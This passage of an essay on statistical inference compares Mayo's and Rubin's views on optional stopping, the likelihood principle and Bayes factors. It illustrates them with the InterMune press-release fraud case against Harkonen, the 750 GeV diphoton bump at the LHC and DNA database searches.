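Rubin answers in his 2024 article that a researcher who hides the earlier tests can make a claim only about the final one. The relevant repetitions are then imaginary studies that each test exactly 200 volunteers once, without the test at 100 or any later tests the researcher might have run if the one at 200 had failed. In those repetitions, a useless tea passes the test 5 percent of the time.

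He compares this to throwing a twenty-sided die until an 8 comes up, which happens on the twentieth throw. That throw did have a 5 percent chance of being an 8, even though the chance of at least one 8 in twenty throws was 64 percent. But a significance test uses an improbable result as evidence about a hypothesis, for example that the die is fair rather than loaded to favor 8. We would expect about one 8 in twenty throws of a fair die, and a person who hears only about the last throw cannot know there were nineteen others.

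I don't see how Rubin's charge of a fallacy of division can apply here. Unlike the jelly bean study, this one tests only one effect, and 0.083 is the probability that the researcher will wrongly conclude that valerian affects sleep.

Rubin could reply, as he does about the outlier, that the two tests address different statistical null hypotheses. That reply is weaker here because the extra volunteers come from the same population as the first 100, whereas removing outliers could define a different population. The average effect of valerian in the population is the same for both tests, so the two null hypotheses are either both true or both false. This makes the study similar to Rubin's own example of an inflated error rate, in which a significant result on any of three tests is enough to reject a single null hypothesis.

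His better reply is the one he gives about green jelly beans, that the article bases its claim on one test. That reply applies whether or not the hypotheses differ.

He adds that researchers can correct for repeated looks without planning the number in advance. Someone who planned five looks but makes a claim based on three should correct for three. This does not keep the overall false positive rate at 5 percent if the researcher decides when to stop based on the results. Suppose the researcher uses a threshold of 0.05 at the first look and 0.025 at the second, if there is one. A useless tea then produces a significant result in about 6.4 percent of studies, because the first look alone produces one in 5 percent.

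Rubin also argues that optional stopping does not bias a claim about the direction of an effect if the researcher would stop for a significant result either way. The false findings would be evenly split between the two directions, but there would be more of them. With two looks, about 4.2 percent of studies of a useless tea would find that it lengthens sleep and another 4.2 percent that it shortens sleep, compared with 2.5 percent each for a single planned test.

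### The likelihood principle

Mayo's position seems to make the evidence depend on plans that a researcher never carried out. Suppose the first 100 volunteers gave p = 0.03 and the researcher stopped there. If the researcher would have recruited another 100 after a non-significant result, Mayo's error rate is still 0.083. The epidemiologist Steven Goodman, whom Mayo quotes in *Auditing*, wrote in 1999 that adjusting a measure of evidence for things that have nothing to do with the data "defies scientific sense".

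Many Bayesians and likelihoodists avoid this consequence by accepting the likelihood principle. It holds that, within a given statistical model, all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of those data under each hypothesis. Under this principle, two experiments provide the same evidence if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor.

Suppose nine out of twelve volunteers sleep longer on the valerian night. One researcher had planned to recruit exactly twelve people. Another had planned to continue until three volunteers failed to sleep longer, which happened with the twelfth. If θ is the chance that a volunteer sleeps longer on the valerian night, the probabilities of the two results are

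Twelve volunteers planned: 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

Stopping at the third failure: 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders of successes and failures. There are fewer for the second researcher because the last result must be a failure. These numbers cancel when we compare two values of θ, so for both researchers the data are 4.8 times as probable if θ is 0.75 as if it is 0.5. The one-sided p-values, however, are 0.073 and 0.033, so only the second result is significant. They differ because a p-value includes the probability of results that did not occur, and the two plans allow different results.

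The valerian researcher's likelihoods are unaffected for the same reason. The decision to stop depends only on the data already collected, so once we know the data, the stopping rule doesn't change how the hypotheses compare. *The likelihood principle, stopping rules, and p-values* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for normally distributed data, where the stopping rule changes the p-value but not the likelihoods.

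Bayesians often measure evidence with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. Someone who sees the data should multiply their odds in favor of the alternative by this factor. On a commonly used scale, a Bayes factor from 3 to 10 is moderate evidence for the alternative, and one from 10 to 30 is strong.

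Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, traces the Bayesian defense of optional stopping to Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage. In 1963 they told psychologists that data mean the same thing whether or not the researcher had planned to collect that amount. They knew that a patient researcher can always reject a true null hypothesis, but they saw this as a defect of significance tests. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers wrote in 2007 that some people feel optional stopping is cheating, but that this feeling is "contradicted by a mathematical analysis". Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Wagenmakers agreed in 2023 that a Bayes factor does not depend on how severely the researcher tested the hypothesis. Roger Rosenkrantz noted in 1977 that the same principle also makes Peirce's requirement of predesignation irrelevant.

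Someone who ignores the stopping rule can still consider the evidence weak. If the alternative hypothesis for the valerian study is that the true effect equals the observed average, the data are about ten times as probable under it as under the null hypothesis. But that alternative was chosen to fit the data. If the alternative instead spreads the possible effects over a bell curve centered on zero, as wide as the variation between individual volunteers, the data are about 1.4 times as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative. Both ratios are the same whether or not the researcher checked the data at 100 volunteers.

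### Mayo's case against Bayes factor tests

Mayo replies that the mathematical analysis Wagenmakers relies on already assumes the likelihood principle. Optional stopping leaves the Bayes factor for a given set of data unchanged, but it raises the probability of getting an impressive one by luck. If the alternative is the value that fits the data best, the Bayes factor is

e^(z²/2)

where z is the distance of the observed average from zero, in standard errors. It is 6.8 for a result just significant at the 5 percent level (z = 1.96) and about 23 when z is 2.5. Because z eventually passes any level, a patient researcher can get as large a Bayes factor as they like in favor of a useless tea.

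Mayo's conclusion that a researcher who ignores the sampling plan can always find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null hypothesis is too strong when the researcher fixes the alternative hypothesis in advance. If the null hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor starts at 1 and its average stays at 1 however much data the researcher collects, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 can succeed at most one time in twenty, since otherwise the average would exceed $1. So no stopping rule can produce a Bayes factor of 20 against a true null hypothesis more than 5 percent of the time.

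Mayo acknowledges a limit of this kind, but only for two exact hypotheses that the researcher chose beforehand, one of which is true. The limit also holds for an alternative that spreads its probability over many values, provided that the null hypothesis is exact and the probabilities are fixed in advance and add up to 1. It is still a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because the limit is 10 percent for a Bayes factor of 10, which counts as strong evidence, and 33 percent for a Bayes factor of 3. It also doesn't protect against searching through many outcomes. A researcher who looks through twenty outcomes for a Bayes factor of 20 has twenty chances, each of up to 5 percent, of finding one even if every null hypothesis is true.

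Mayo gives the example of a trial that fails to show a benefit, after which the researcher searches the patients by age, sex, job and so on until some subgroup seems to do better. The Bayes factor for that subgroup is the same as if the researcher had named it beforehand, but a Bayesian can assign the hypothesis a low prior probability. Mayo answers that the search was bad at exposing errors, and would be even if the hypothesis were believable, so a low prior doesn't address the problem.

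Bayesians can guard against false rejections by assigning a substantial prior probability, often one half, to the null hypothesis and spreading the rest over the possible effects. Jerome Cornfield argued in 1966 that anyone who worries about rejecting a null hypothesis must think it might be true, and should give it a non-zero probability. Mayo objects that this makes it too easy to miss a small effect. With 10,000 volunteers, an average difference 2.5 standard errors from zero has a p-value of 0.012, yet if the possible effects follow the bell curve used above, the data are about 4.4 times as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. A Bayesian can reply that the observed difference is much closer to zero than most of the effects the alternative allows.

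Mayo also complains that a Bayes factor may compare only two of many possible hypotheses. A single white swan is infinitely strong evidence for "90 percent of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly shows that the figure is 90 percent.

Van Dongen and colleagues nevertheless want to account for severity. They propose that we have evidence for a claim only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the test had a low probability of giving misleading evidence for the claim if its competitor were true. Mayo points out that the second condition is an error probability, which is irrelevant under the likelihood principle once the data are collected. The likelihoodist Richard Royall accepted this, and considered such probabilities important for planning a study but irrelevant to interpreting its results. Mayo recommends that users of Bayes factors also report how severely the data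 have tested their claims. She notes that regulators already do something similar when they simulate the Type I error rates of Bayesian trials.

Her objection is strongest against people who want both Bayes factors and protection against false positives from hidden searches. It is weaker against someone like Royall, who does not treat error rates as a measure of evidence.

### Two reasons for ignoring the earlier look

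Rubin and the Bayesians can all ignore the test at 100, but for conflicting reasons. Rubin keeps error rates and changes what they refer to. In the example with twelve volunteers, his approach would give a p-value of 0.073 or 0.033 depending on which stopping rule the article reported, while a likelihoodist would say the evidence is the same. If the valerian researcher disclosed both looks and based one claim on them, Rubin would want a correction, but Edwards and his coauthors would not.

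Bayesians do not defend the p-value that Rubin defends. Mayo notes in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* that followers of the likelihood principle can still point out that a significance test's p-value is invalid. A Bayesian could therefore agree with her that 0.03 is the wrong p-value for the valerian study, and add that the correct p-value would not measure the evidence either.

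Rubin's position is harder to defend on this point than either of the others. A likelihoodist ignores every result that did not occur, and Mayo counts every result that would have led the researcher to announce an effect. Rubin also counts results that did not occur, but only those that fit the published description. His 0.05 covers all the ways 200 volunteers might have produced a significant difference, but not the ways the first 100 might have done so. A researcher who leaves a test out of the article therefore also removes it from the error rate.

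## The InterMune press release and United States v. Harkonen

In 2002, W. Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of the drug company InterMune, issued a press release announcing that one of its drugs prolonged the lives of some patients with a fatal lung disease, with a p-value of 0.004. In 2009, a federal jury in California convicted him of wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to deceive people for gain. Prosecutors objected to what Harkonen had left out, including the search that produced the p-value, but they did not dispute the calculation.

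### A failed trial and three more analyses

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a disease in which scarring gradually destroys the lungs. American regulators had approved the drug interferon gamma-1b, sold as Actimmune, for two rare childhood diseases. After an Austrian study of 18 patients suggested that it might help people with IPF, InterMune began a large trial in 2000. According to the review *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*, the trial enrolled 330 patients at 58 centers. The researchers randomly assigned 162 patients to the drug and 168 to a placebo, and neither patients nor researchers knew who was getting which.

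The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. Government lawyers wrote it to defend the conviction, but they drew largely on testimony from InterMune's own staff and advisers.

Before seeing any results, the researchers chose progression-free survival as the primary endpoint, the main outcome the trial was meant to test. Progression-free survival meant that a patient was alive and had not lost lung capacity. The researchers also listed ten secondary endpoints, in order of clinical relevance, and eight exploratory ones. They ranked survival seventh among the secondary endpoints, partly because they expected too few deaths for a reliable analysis.

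The drug missed the primary endpoint and all ten secondary ones. But fewer patients had died on the drug than on the placebo, and InterMune's chief biostatistician, Michael Crager, suggested a new trial with survival as its primary endpoint. He also looked at survival among patients with relatively good lung function. When Harkonen saw that result, he told Crager to divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, using boundaries the company chose, and to combine the mild and moderate cases.

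| Analysis | Planned in advance? | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on the placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression-free survival, all patients | Yes, as the primary endpoint | | | 0.52 |
| Survival, all patients | Yes, as the seventh secondary endpoint | 10% | 17% | 0.084 |
| Survival, patients with better lung function | No | 3 of 90 | 12 of 92 | 0.024 |
| Survival, mild and moderate cases | No | 6 of 126 | 21 of 128 | 0.004 |

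The last analysis left out 76 patients with severe disease. Subtracting the other deaths from the totals leaves about 10 deaths among the 36 severe patients on the drug and about 7 among the 40 on the placebo. The p-value fell from 0.084 to 0.004 when Crager excluded this group, which had done worse on the drug than on the placebo. The researcher in Rubin's self-esteem example did the same with one outlier. A drug might well help only people whose lungs are not yet badly scarred, but nobody had proposed this before the results came in.

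### What InterMune announced

The August 2002 press release had the headline "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". A subheading claimed a 70 percent reduction in mortality among patients with mild to moderate disease, and the text called this result statistically significant (p = 0.004). Harkonen predicted peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year.

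InterMune disclosed that the primary result was not significant, but immediately added that the drug had shown a "strong positive trend" in survival among all patients and a significant benefit in the mild and moderate cases. It did not disclose that the trial had missed every secondary endpoint, including survival, or that the company had defined the subgroup after seeing the data.

Several people had warned Harkonen about the result. Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician who chaired the outside committee monitoring the trial, told him the trial had not shown a meaningful benefit. Marc Walton of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that no p-value for the survival data could be meaningful once the primary endpoint had failed. Harkonen told Crager not to send the FDA all of the subgroup analyses, because the company did not want to appear to be repeating them in search of a better result.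 He also kept everyone with clinical or statistical training from seeing a complete draft of the press release.

A later trial, INSPIRE, tested the claim on new patients. It enrolled 826 people whose lung function was above set limits and compared deaths from any cause. The investigators stopped it early for futility, meaning it was unlikely to show a benefit if it continued. *Clinical use of biomarkers of survival in pulmonary fibrosis* reports that they found no difference in survival, and that they had designed the trial to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a halving of deaths. The chance of detecting a real reduction of 70 percent would have been even higher.

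The subgroup result was most likely due largely or entirely to chance. That does not settle whether the press release was misleading in 2002, because Harkonen would have left out the same information if the drug had worked.

### What the courts decided

The jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. When it refused to set the verdict aside, the district court gave three reasons why a jury could find the press release false or fraudulent. The headline claimed a survival benefit although the planned test of survival had failed. The wording implied that the drug caused the difference, although witnesses testified that p-values are unreliable for subgroups chosen after the primary endpoint has failed. The release as a whole presented a failed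 study as a success. The court accepted that a company may put a positive spin on its results if it does so with "candor and disclosure".

In *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. Harkonen argued that he had taken part in a genuine scientific debate. The judges replied that genuine debates are by definition not fraudulent, so he was in effect claiming innocence, and the jury had found otherwise. They also held that a misleading statement can be fraudulent even if it is not literally false. They wrote that Harkonen's "scientific methods were not on trial", and that the issue was whether he had presented his analyses misleadingly. They cited an InterMune biostatistician's testimony that analyses made after the fact are good science for suggesting hypotheses, but that he "winced" at how conclusive the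 press release made the results sound.

The courts therefore did not rule that researchers must adjust p-values for multiple tests, or that 0.004 was the wrong number. They also did not decide whether Actimmune worked. The jury heard that such p-values are unreliable, but it heard only one side, because Harkonen's lawyer called no statistical or medical expert. The defense first presented its strongest expert statements at sentencing, and the appeals court refused to overturn the verdict on evidence the jury had never considered. The appeals court's opinion was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

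Harkonen then asked the Supreme Court whether a conclusion about which scientists may reasonably disagree can count as fraud. In December 2013 the Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Harkonen v. United States*, 2013), which is not a ruling on the merits.

He next sought a writ of coram nobis, a rare order that can undo a conviction after ordinary appeals are over. He argued that his lawyer should have called the experts, and that a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*, had changed the law. In *Matrixx*, the Court had held that a drug company may have to tell investors about reports of side effects even if those reports are not statistically significant. The government had supported that position, and Harkonen's lawyers accused it of inconsistency for prosecuting him over a conclusion drawn from data that were not statistically significant. In *United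 States of America v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D* (2017), the Ninth Circuit called his evidence "compelling", especially in light of *Matrixx*, but found no injustice serious enough for the writ. It also held that the decision not to call the experts was reasonable, since the lawyer thought his cross-examination of the government's witnesses had gone well.

A second petition to the Supreme Court failed in 2018. President Donald Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021, which forgave the offense but did not overturn the verdict.

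The comparison with *Matrixx* is weaker than it looks. A report of a possible side effect can matter to investors long before anyone has proved that the drug caused it. Harkonen, however, told readers that the data demonstrated a benefit, rather than suggesting a possible benefit that deserved further study.

### The statistical defense

In September 2013 the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Timothy Lash and the lawyer Nathan Schachtman urged the Supreme Court to take the case. Schachtman announced their brief in *Urging Review and Reversal, Scientists File Amicus Brief in the Harkonen Case* (2013). They argued that scientists have "no consensus whether, when, or how to adjust p-values" for multiple testing, a view Rothman had long held. If they are right, a researcher who reports an unadjusted p-value is taking a defensible position in an open dispute, and a court should not punish that.

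They were right that scientists disagree about adjustment. But a scientist who rejects it can still tell readers that the subgroup was chosen after the fact, and the prosecution's case required only that of Harkonen. The Department of Justice added that the experts who supported him at sentencing had at most called a survival benefit a defensible inference from inconclusive data, a much weaker claim than the press release made.

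Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen*, a commentary for scientists worried about being prosecuted, likewise explains that the government had to prove that Harkonen knowingly took part in a scheme to defraud and intended to deceive. Disagreeing with his interpretation would not have been enough. The commentary also notes that the *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the clinical trial described the results much more cautiously than the press release did.

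Mayo first answered the defense with a fictional case. *Tour III Auditing* opens with the trial of Dr. Paul Hack, the head of a drug company, whose study missed all ten of its planned endpoints. He orders his analyst to keep dividing up the data until a positive result turns up, then reports it to doctors and shareholders as an impressive benefit.

In the first round, the prosecution argues that a p-value from such a search is not an actual p-value. In the second, Hack's defenders reply that the need for such adjustments is a defect of significance tests, since a researcher's intentions have no bearing on what the data show. A third group adds the usual complaints about p-values, such as that people misread them as the probability that a result is due to chance. Hack's lawyer concludes that scientists disagree about basic philosophy, and that holding his client accountable would be like banning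 free discussion.

Mayo agrees with the defenders that scientists should be free to explore. She objects that Hack claimed to have found something that chance would rarely produce, when chance often produces it after a search like his. She also warns his defenders that anyone who adopts a method on which the search makes no difference has no statistical grounds for criticizing him.

Five years after the Rothman brief, Harkonen's side told the Supreme Court that the American Statistical Association's 2016 principles on p-values were new evidence against the theory behind his conviction. In *My paper, “P values on Trial” is out in Harvard Data Science* (2020), Mayo objects that his side left out the principle on full reporting, which warns that reporting only the analyses with certain p-values makes those p-values "essentially uninterpretable".

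She then argues the other side. The same document mentions alternatives to significance tests, and under some of them, such as methods based on the likelihood principle, the search doesn't matter. Readers who take these alternatives seriously could conclude that Harkonen did nothing wrong, so she thinks parts of the Association's message are in tension with each other. She leaves the judgment about Harkonen to readers.

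In the comments on her article, Michael Lew, who defends likelihood methods, answered that a likelihood function would not have helped Harkonen, because no statistical procedure protects against deliberate misuse. The statistician Richard Gill said that his prior would change dramatically depending on why someone had chosen to report a particular likelihood ratio. Mayo replied that likelihoodists do not use priors, and that someone who finds all the evidence in the ratio has no obligation to say how they obtained it.

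Mayo sets aside whether the press release amounted to wire fraud, but she says there could be no hint of wrongdoing if it were acceptable to treat subgroups chosen afterward in the same way as planned endpoints. This seems too strong. A doctor who reads that a large trial demonstrated a survival benefit will assume that the trial was designed to test for one. Harkonen knew that the repeated analyses would make a bad impression on the FDA, and gave that as his reason for holding some of them back. Hiding a fact that readers care about deceives them, even if they should not have cared about it.

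### How much the search weakens 0.004

On Mayo's view, the p-value of 0.004 has to be adjusted for the search that produced it. Under the Bonferroni correction, it would remain significant after 12 tests (12 × 0.004 = 0.048) but not after 13 (0.052), so whether it does depends on which tests are counted. Counting only the three rounds of subgroup analysis gives 0.012. Adding the primary endpoint and the ten secondary ones makes 14 tests and gives 0.056, and adding the eight exploratory endpoints gives 0.088. These figures are rough. Counting the three subgroups in the second round separately would raise them, while accounting for the many patients shared among the survival tests would lower them.

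The result is therefore near the usual threshold, and Mayo's charge fits Harkonen less well than it fits Dr. Hack. If a drug does nothing, it takes about 170 independent tests to make at least one p-value of 0.004 or lower more likely than not. As far as the trial record shows, InterMune's staff ran far fewer. But combining nineteen endpoints with nine ways of choosing a subgroup gives 171 possible analyses, though they would overlap heavily. A witness testified that Harkonen said Crager would "cut that data and slice it" until they had the results they wanted. Nobody knows when he would have stopped if the analysis by lung function had not given the result he wanted.

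If researchers would have published a result at any p-value below 0.05, one can adjust for that selection by dividing the p-value by 0.05, which turns 0.004 into 0.08. But the first subgroup had already reached 0.024, and Harkonen asked for more analyses. His threshold for publishing was apparently not 0.05, and only he could have said what it was.

In Rubin's view, InterMune's claim about patients with mild to moderate disease is based on one test, so its error rate is 0.05 and the p-value of 0.004 remains valid.

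In a note to his 2026 article, Rubin goes further and argues that a researcher who tested only green jelly beans could leave the color out of the report to avoid awkward questions, and the error rate would still be valid. If color later turned out to matter, the claim about jelly beans in general would be wrong, but the original statistical inference would stand. By the same reasoning, InterMune could have described its 254 mild and moderate cases as "patients with IPF" and kept its p-value of 0.004. A valid error rate would therefore give little assurance to a doctor whose patient has severe disease.

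Rubin's approach does not justify InterMune's headline. The company claimed a survival benefit in IPF, but its test of survival in all 330 patients gave a p-value of 0.084. That result is not significant at the 5 percent level, so a reader can reject the claim without knowing about any search. The nonsignificant result was also the district court's first reason for calling the press release false.

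### When hidden null results bias a claim

Rubin accepts that, whatever the error rate, hidden null results can bias a substantive claim if they are evidence of absence and bear on that claim. A null result is evidence of absence, in his view, when the test was powerful enough that it would very probably have detected a real effect. He thinks a researcher may ignore a null result from a weak test unless somebody pools it with others in a meta-analysis, and that hiding a significant result that contradicts the claim is worse than hiding a null one. A study that finds no link between M&Ms and acne, for example, does not bear on a claim about jelly beans.

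InterMune's test of survival among all patients gave a p-value of 0.084, which is not evidence that the drug fails to prolong life and, if anything, is weak evidence of a benefit. Even if the drug really reduced deaths from 17 to 10 percent, a trial with 330 patients would miss the 0.05 threshold more than half the time.

The primary endpoint is a better candidate, because the researchers had designed the trial around it and the result was nowhere near significant. Fleming testified that the results were entirely consistent with the drug having no effect. They might also have been consistent with a modest benefit, so they do not by themselves show that the drug had no effect. But *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases* reports that the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity, even though patients with milder disease seemed to live longer. Together, these results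 make a substantial effect on the course of the disease unlikely.

The relevance of the primary endpoint is more open to argument. Fleming told the jury that its failure cast doubt on how the drug was thought to work. If Actimmune prolongs life by slowing lung damage, and it does not slow the damage, then a difference in deaths is probably due to chance. Crager had told Harkonen that they had no evidence of how the drug could be improving survival, and Walton called the finding almost an anomaly. But *Clinical use of biomarkers of survival in pulmonary fibrosis* questions whether changes in lung function are a valid guide to survival, given the confusing results of several trials, and a drug could in principle prevent deaths in some other way. Still, *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* explains that the primary endpoint counted deaths as well as declining lung function, so a large survival benefit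 should have had some effect on it. On balance, the failed result seems relevant, and a company that hid it would have biased its claim by Rubin's own standard.

InterMune disclosed the missed primary endpoint but hid the ten missed secondary endpoints. Whether those meet Rubin's conditions depends on how well the trial could have detected an effect on each one. InterMune also hid how it had chosen the subgroup. Rubin's conditions do not cover that, because the order in which Crager ran the analyses is not a null result.

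Both sides can therefore reject the headline, Mayo because the search was a poor test of the claim and Rubin because the data for all patients did not support it. They disagree about the narrower sentence on mild and moderate cases. If InterMune had published only that sentence, the 0.084 for all patients and the failed endpoints, without disclosing when it chose the subgroup, Mayo would call the 0.004 misleading. Rubin would accept it as a statistical result and leave critics to ask why the company had divided the patients at that point.

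Rubin relies on such criticism to expose biased claims, but here the critics could do little until it was too late. No data from the trial were public when the press release came out, and Harkonen had kept the company's own experts away from the draft. Fleming read the press release only after it came out, and he wrote InterMune a harsh letter. The company later issued a second press release but never retracted the first, which its sales force went on using to promote the drug.

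## Two searches reported in full: a possible particle and a DNA match

InterMune hid its search, so nobody can say exactly how much the search weakened the result. Physicists looking for new particles and police looking for a suspect also search many possibilities and act on the one that stands out, but they can usually report where they looked. Mayo thinks the physicists must correct their result for the search but the police need not.

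### The bump at 750 GeV

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together, and two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, record the collisions with separate detectors. Some collisions produce a pair of photons. From the photons' energies and directions, physicists calculate the mass of a particle that would have produced them by decaying. They measure this mass in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV, and the Higgs boson's is about 125 GeV. The number of pairs produced by known processes, called the background, falls smoothly as mass increases. A new particle would add a bump at its own mass.

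In December 2015 both teams showed a bump near 750 GeV. The null hypothesis was that the background accounted for every pair. Physicists usually express a p-value as a number of standard deviations (σ) on a bell curve, counting only the upper tail. A result of 3σ corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 740, and 5σ, the customary threshold for claiming a discovery, to about 1 in 3.5 million.

The ATLAS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, reported an excess of photon pairs with a local significance of 3.9σ. This means that the background alone would produce so large an excess at that particular mass about 1 time in 21,000. But the team had searched every mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV, and a range of widths at each mass, because short-lived particles produce broader bumps. The global significance, which is based on the probability of an equally significant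 excess anywhere in the search, was only 2.1σ, or about 1 in 56. The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions*, combined its data from 2012 and 2015 and reported 3.4σ locally and 1.6σ globally.

### How physicists correct for the search

Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, measure it by the trial factor, the global p-value divided by the local one. The trial factor was roughly 370 for ATLAS and roughly 160 for CMS.

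Unlike a set of twenty jelly bean colors, a range of masses contains no definite number of tests. Tests at 750 GeV and 751 GeV use nearly the same photon pairs and almost always agree. ATLAS therefore simulated a large number of data sets that contained only background, searched each one over the same masses and widths, and recorded the smallest p-value in each. The global p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose smallest p-value was at least as small as the one from the real data. Mayo recommends the same calculation for the smallest of twenty p-values. Simulation also accounts for the overlap between tests, because the simulated tests overlap in the same way as the real ones.

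This becomes slow for very small p-values. Gross and Vitells estimate that a 5σ result would require about ten million simulations, and they propose a shortcut. Imagine plotting the strength of the excess at every mass, which gives a curve with hills and valleys. If the highest hill reaches a certain level, the curve must either have started above that level or have crossed it on the way up. High crossings are rare, but low ones are common enough to count in a few simulations. A result by the statistician R. B. Davies then converts the number of low crossings into a limit on the global p-value:

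global p ≤ local p + N × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

Here c is the square of the local significance, c₀ is the low level, and N is the average number of times the curve rises through c₀. In Gross and Vitells's example, N was 4.34 at c₀ = 0.5, averaged over 100 simulations. For an excess of 4σ, c is 16 and the global p-value is about 0.0019. The local p-value is about 0.00006, so the trial factor is about 30. Both p-values count dips as well as bumps.

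The mass range in this example behaves like five or six independent regions. The trial factor is much larger than six because the search also picks the best mass within each region. The factor grows with the significance of the bump, so a fixed multiplier like Bonferroni's would not work. CMS used a version of this shortcut, counting the crossings in its own data. It then ran simulations to allow for the different widths and types of particle it had tried.

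### What the 2016 data showed

The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, found no excess near 750 GeV in a 2016 sample about four times the size of its 2015 one. At a conference in Chicago that August, ATLAS also reported no significant excess at that mass in its new data (Lenzi, 2016, *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*). By the end of the year ATLAS had ten times as much new data as old, and *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2017) confirmed that the bump had not returned. Better processing of the 2015 data alone had already reduced the peak from 3.9σ to 3.3σ.

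| Data | Mass of the bump | Local significance | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 | 750 GeV | 3.9σ (1 in 21,000) | 2.1σ (1 in 56) |
| CMS, 2012 and 2015 | 750 GeV | 3.4σ (1 in 3,000) | 1.6σ (1 in 18) |
| ATLAS, 2015 and 2016 | 730 GeV | 2.6σ (1 in 210) | None |
| CMS, 2012, 2015 and 2016 | 750 GeV | 1.9σ (1 in 35) | Below 1σ |

ATLAS's combined data still had a bump with a local p-value of about 0.005, which most psychology journals would treat as strong evidence. Yet more than half of the simulated searches with no particle produced a more significant bump somewhere in the range. A reader who saw only the local p-value could not tell this.

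In 2015, ATLAS's global figure of 1 in 56 did not settle whether the bump was a new particle either. It is below 0.05, so researchers in a field with that threshold would have called the bump significant even after the correction.

### Rubin's two inferences

The local and global figures look like Rubin's individual and joint inferences. The local figure is about a particle at 750 GeV, and the global figure is about a particle anywhere in the range. He could accept both, each for its own claim, and the teams published both. But if ATLAS had reported only the test at 750 GeV, he would, on his approach, also have accepted the local figure of 1 in 21,000.

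The comparison is inexact because each jelly bean color has its own null hypothesis, so Rubin can say that the test of green is about green alone. The tests in the mass search share one null hypothesis. Gross and Vitells point out that the particle's mass does not appear in that hypothesis, which describes a background with no bump and so no bump location. ATLAS fitted the same background to the whole mass range whichever mass it was testing. A team that would announce a particle at any mass therefore has many chances to reject that one hypothesis even if it is true, and Rubin agrees that a correction is then necessary.

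He could answer that the null hypothesis for 750 GeV should be "there is no particle at this mass, whatever exists elsewhere". A physicist whose theory had predicted a particle at 750 GeV would want to test that. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, agree that the local p-value is straightforward to interpret when the mass is known in advance. By 2016 everyone knew from the 2015 data which mass to test, so the local figures for the 2016 data alone needed hardly any correction. The largest excess ATLAS found in those data between 700 and 800 GeV was 1.8σ, for a narrow bump at 780 GeV.

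One could also have used one team's bump to choose where to look in the other's data. The ATLAS data best fit a broad bump, with a width of about 6 percent of the mass. For a bump of about that width, the CMS data from 2012 and 2015 gave a local significance of 2.3σ, or roughly 1 in 90. This agreement made the 2015 result more interesting than either global figure suggests, but it turned out to be chance.

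### How far "elsewhere" extends

The correction was possible because the teams had stated which masses and widths they searched, so a computer could repeat the search on data without a particle. CMS had also settled its rules for selecting photon pairs before looking at the data in the search region. InterMune's search had no such limits.

Choosing the range still takes judgment. Grosso and colleagues describe a graduate student who takes "elsewhere" to mean the masses in one analysis. The head of a search program might include every analysis in the program, and the head of the laboratory might include every analysis at every experiment. An excess of 3σ might excite the student and mean nothing to the others. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016), a review written after the bump had disappeared, concludes that a truly global significance is hard or impossible to estimate thoroughly.

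This is the objection that Frane attributes to Rubin, that nobody can say which tests belong to a family. Physicists deal with it by convention, reporting the global p-value for the range in the published analysis and relying on the 5σ threshold to allow for searches outside that range. Grosso and colleagues add that a global p-value is incomplete without a description in the article of what "elsewhere" covered. Broader corrections are sometimes feasible. An earlier experiment, CDF, searched 5,036 mass distributions at once and simulated the entire search.

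Neither figure accounts for the choice of background model. In January 2016, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, replaced ATLAS's formula for the background with a more flexible one, and the local significance fell from 3.9σ to 2σ. They argued that the low-mass data had almost entirely determined ATLAS's curve, which therefore fitted poorly near the bump. In its published article, ATLAS reported testing whether the data required a more complicated formula and finding that they did not. Gelman and Loken would call the choice of formula a forking path, and a simulation that assumes ATLAS's formula cannot correct for it. But critics could raise the problem within weeks because ATLAS had disclosed the formula.

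### Searching a database for the source of a sample

Police who find DNA at a crime scene but have no suspect can compare it with a database of DNA profiles. A profile records which variants a person carries at a set of markers, places in the genome where people differ. If the search finds one match among several hundred thousand people, the police have picked out the one striking result, much as the jelly bean researcher did. In *Auditing*, Mayo says, as she and Cox did in 2006, that an error statistician does not have to correct for this.

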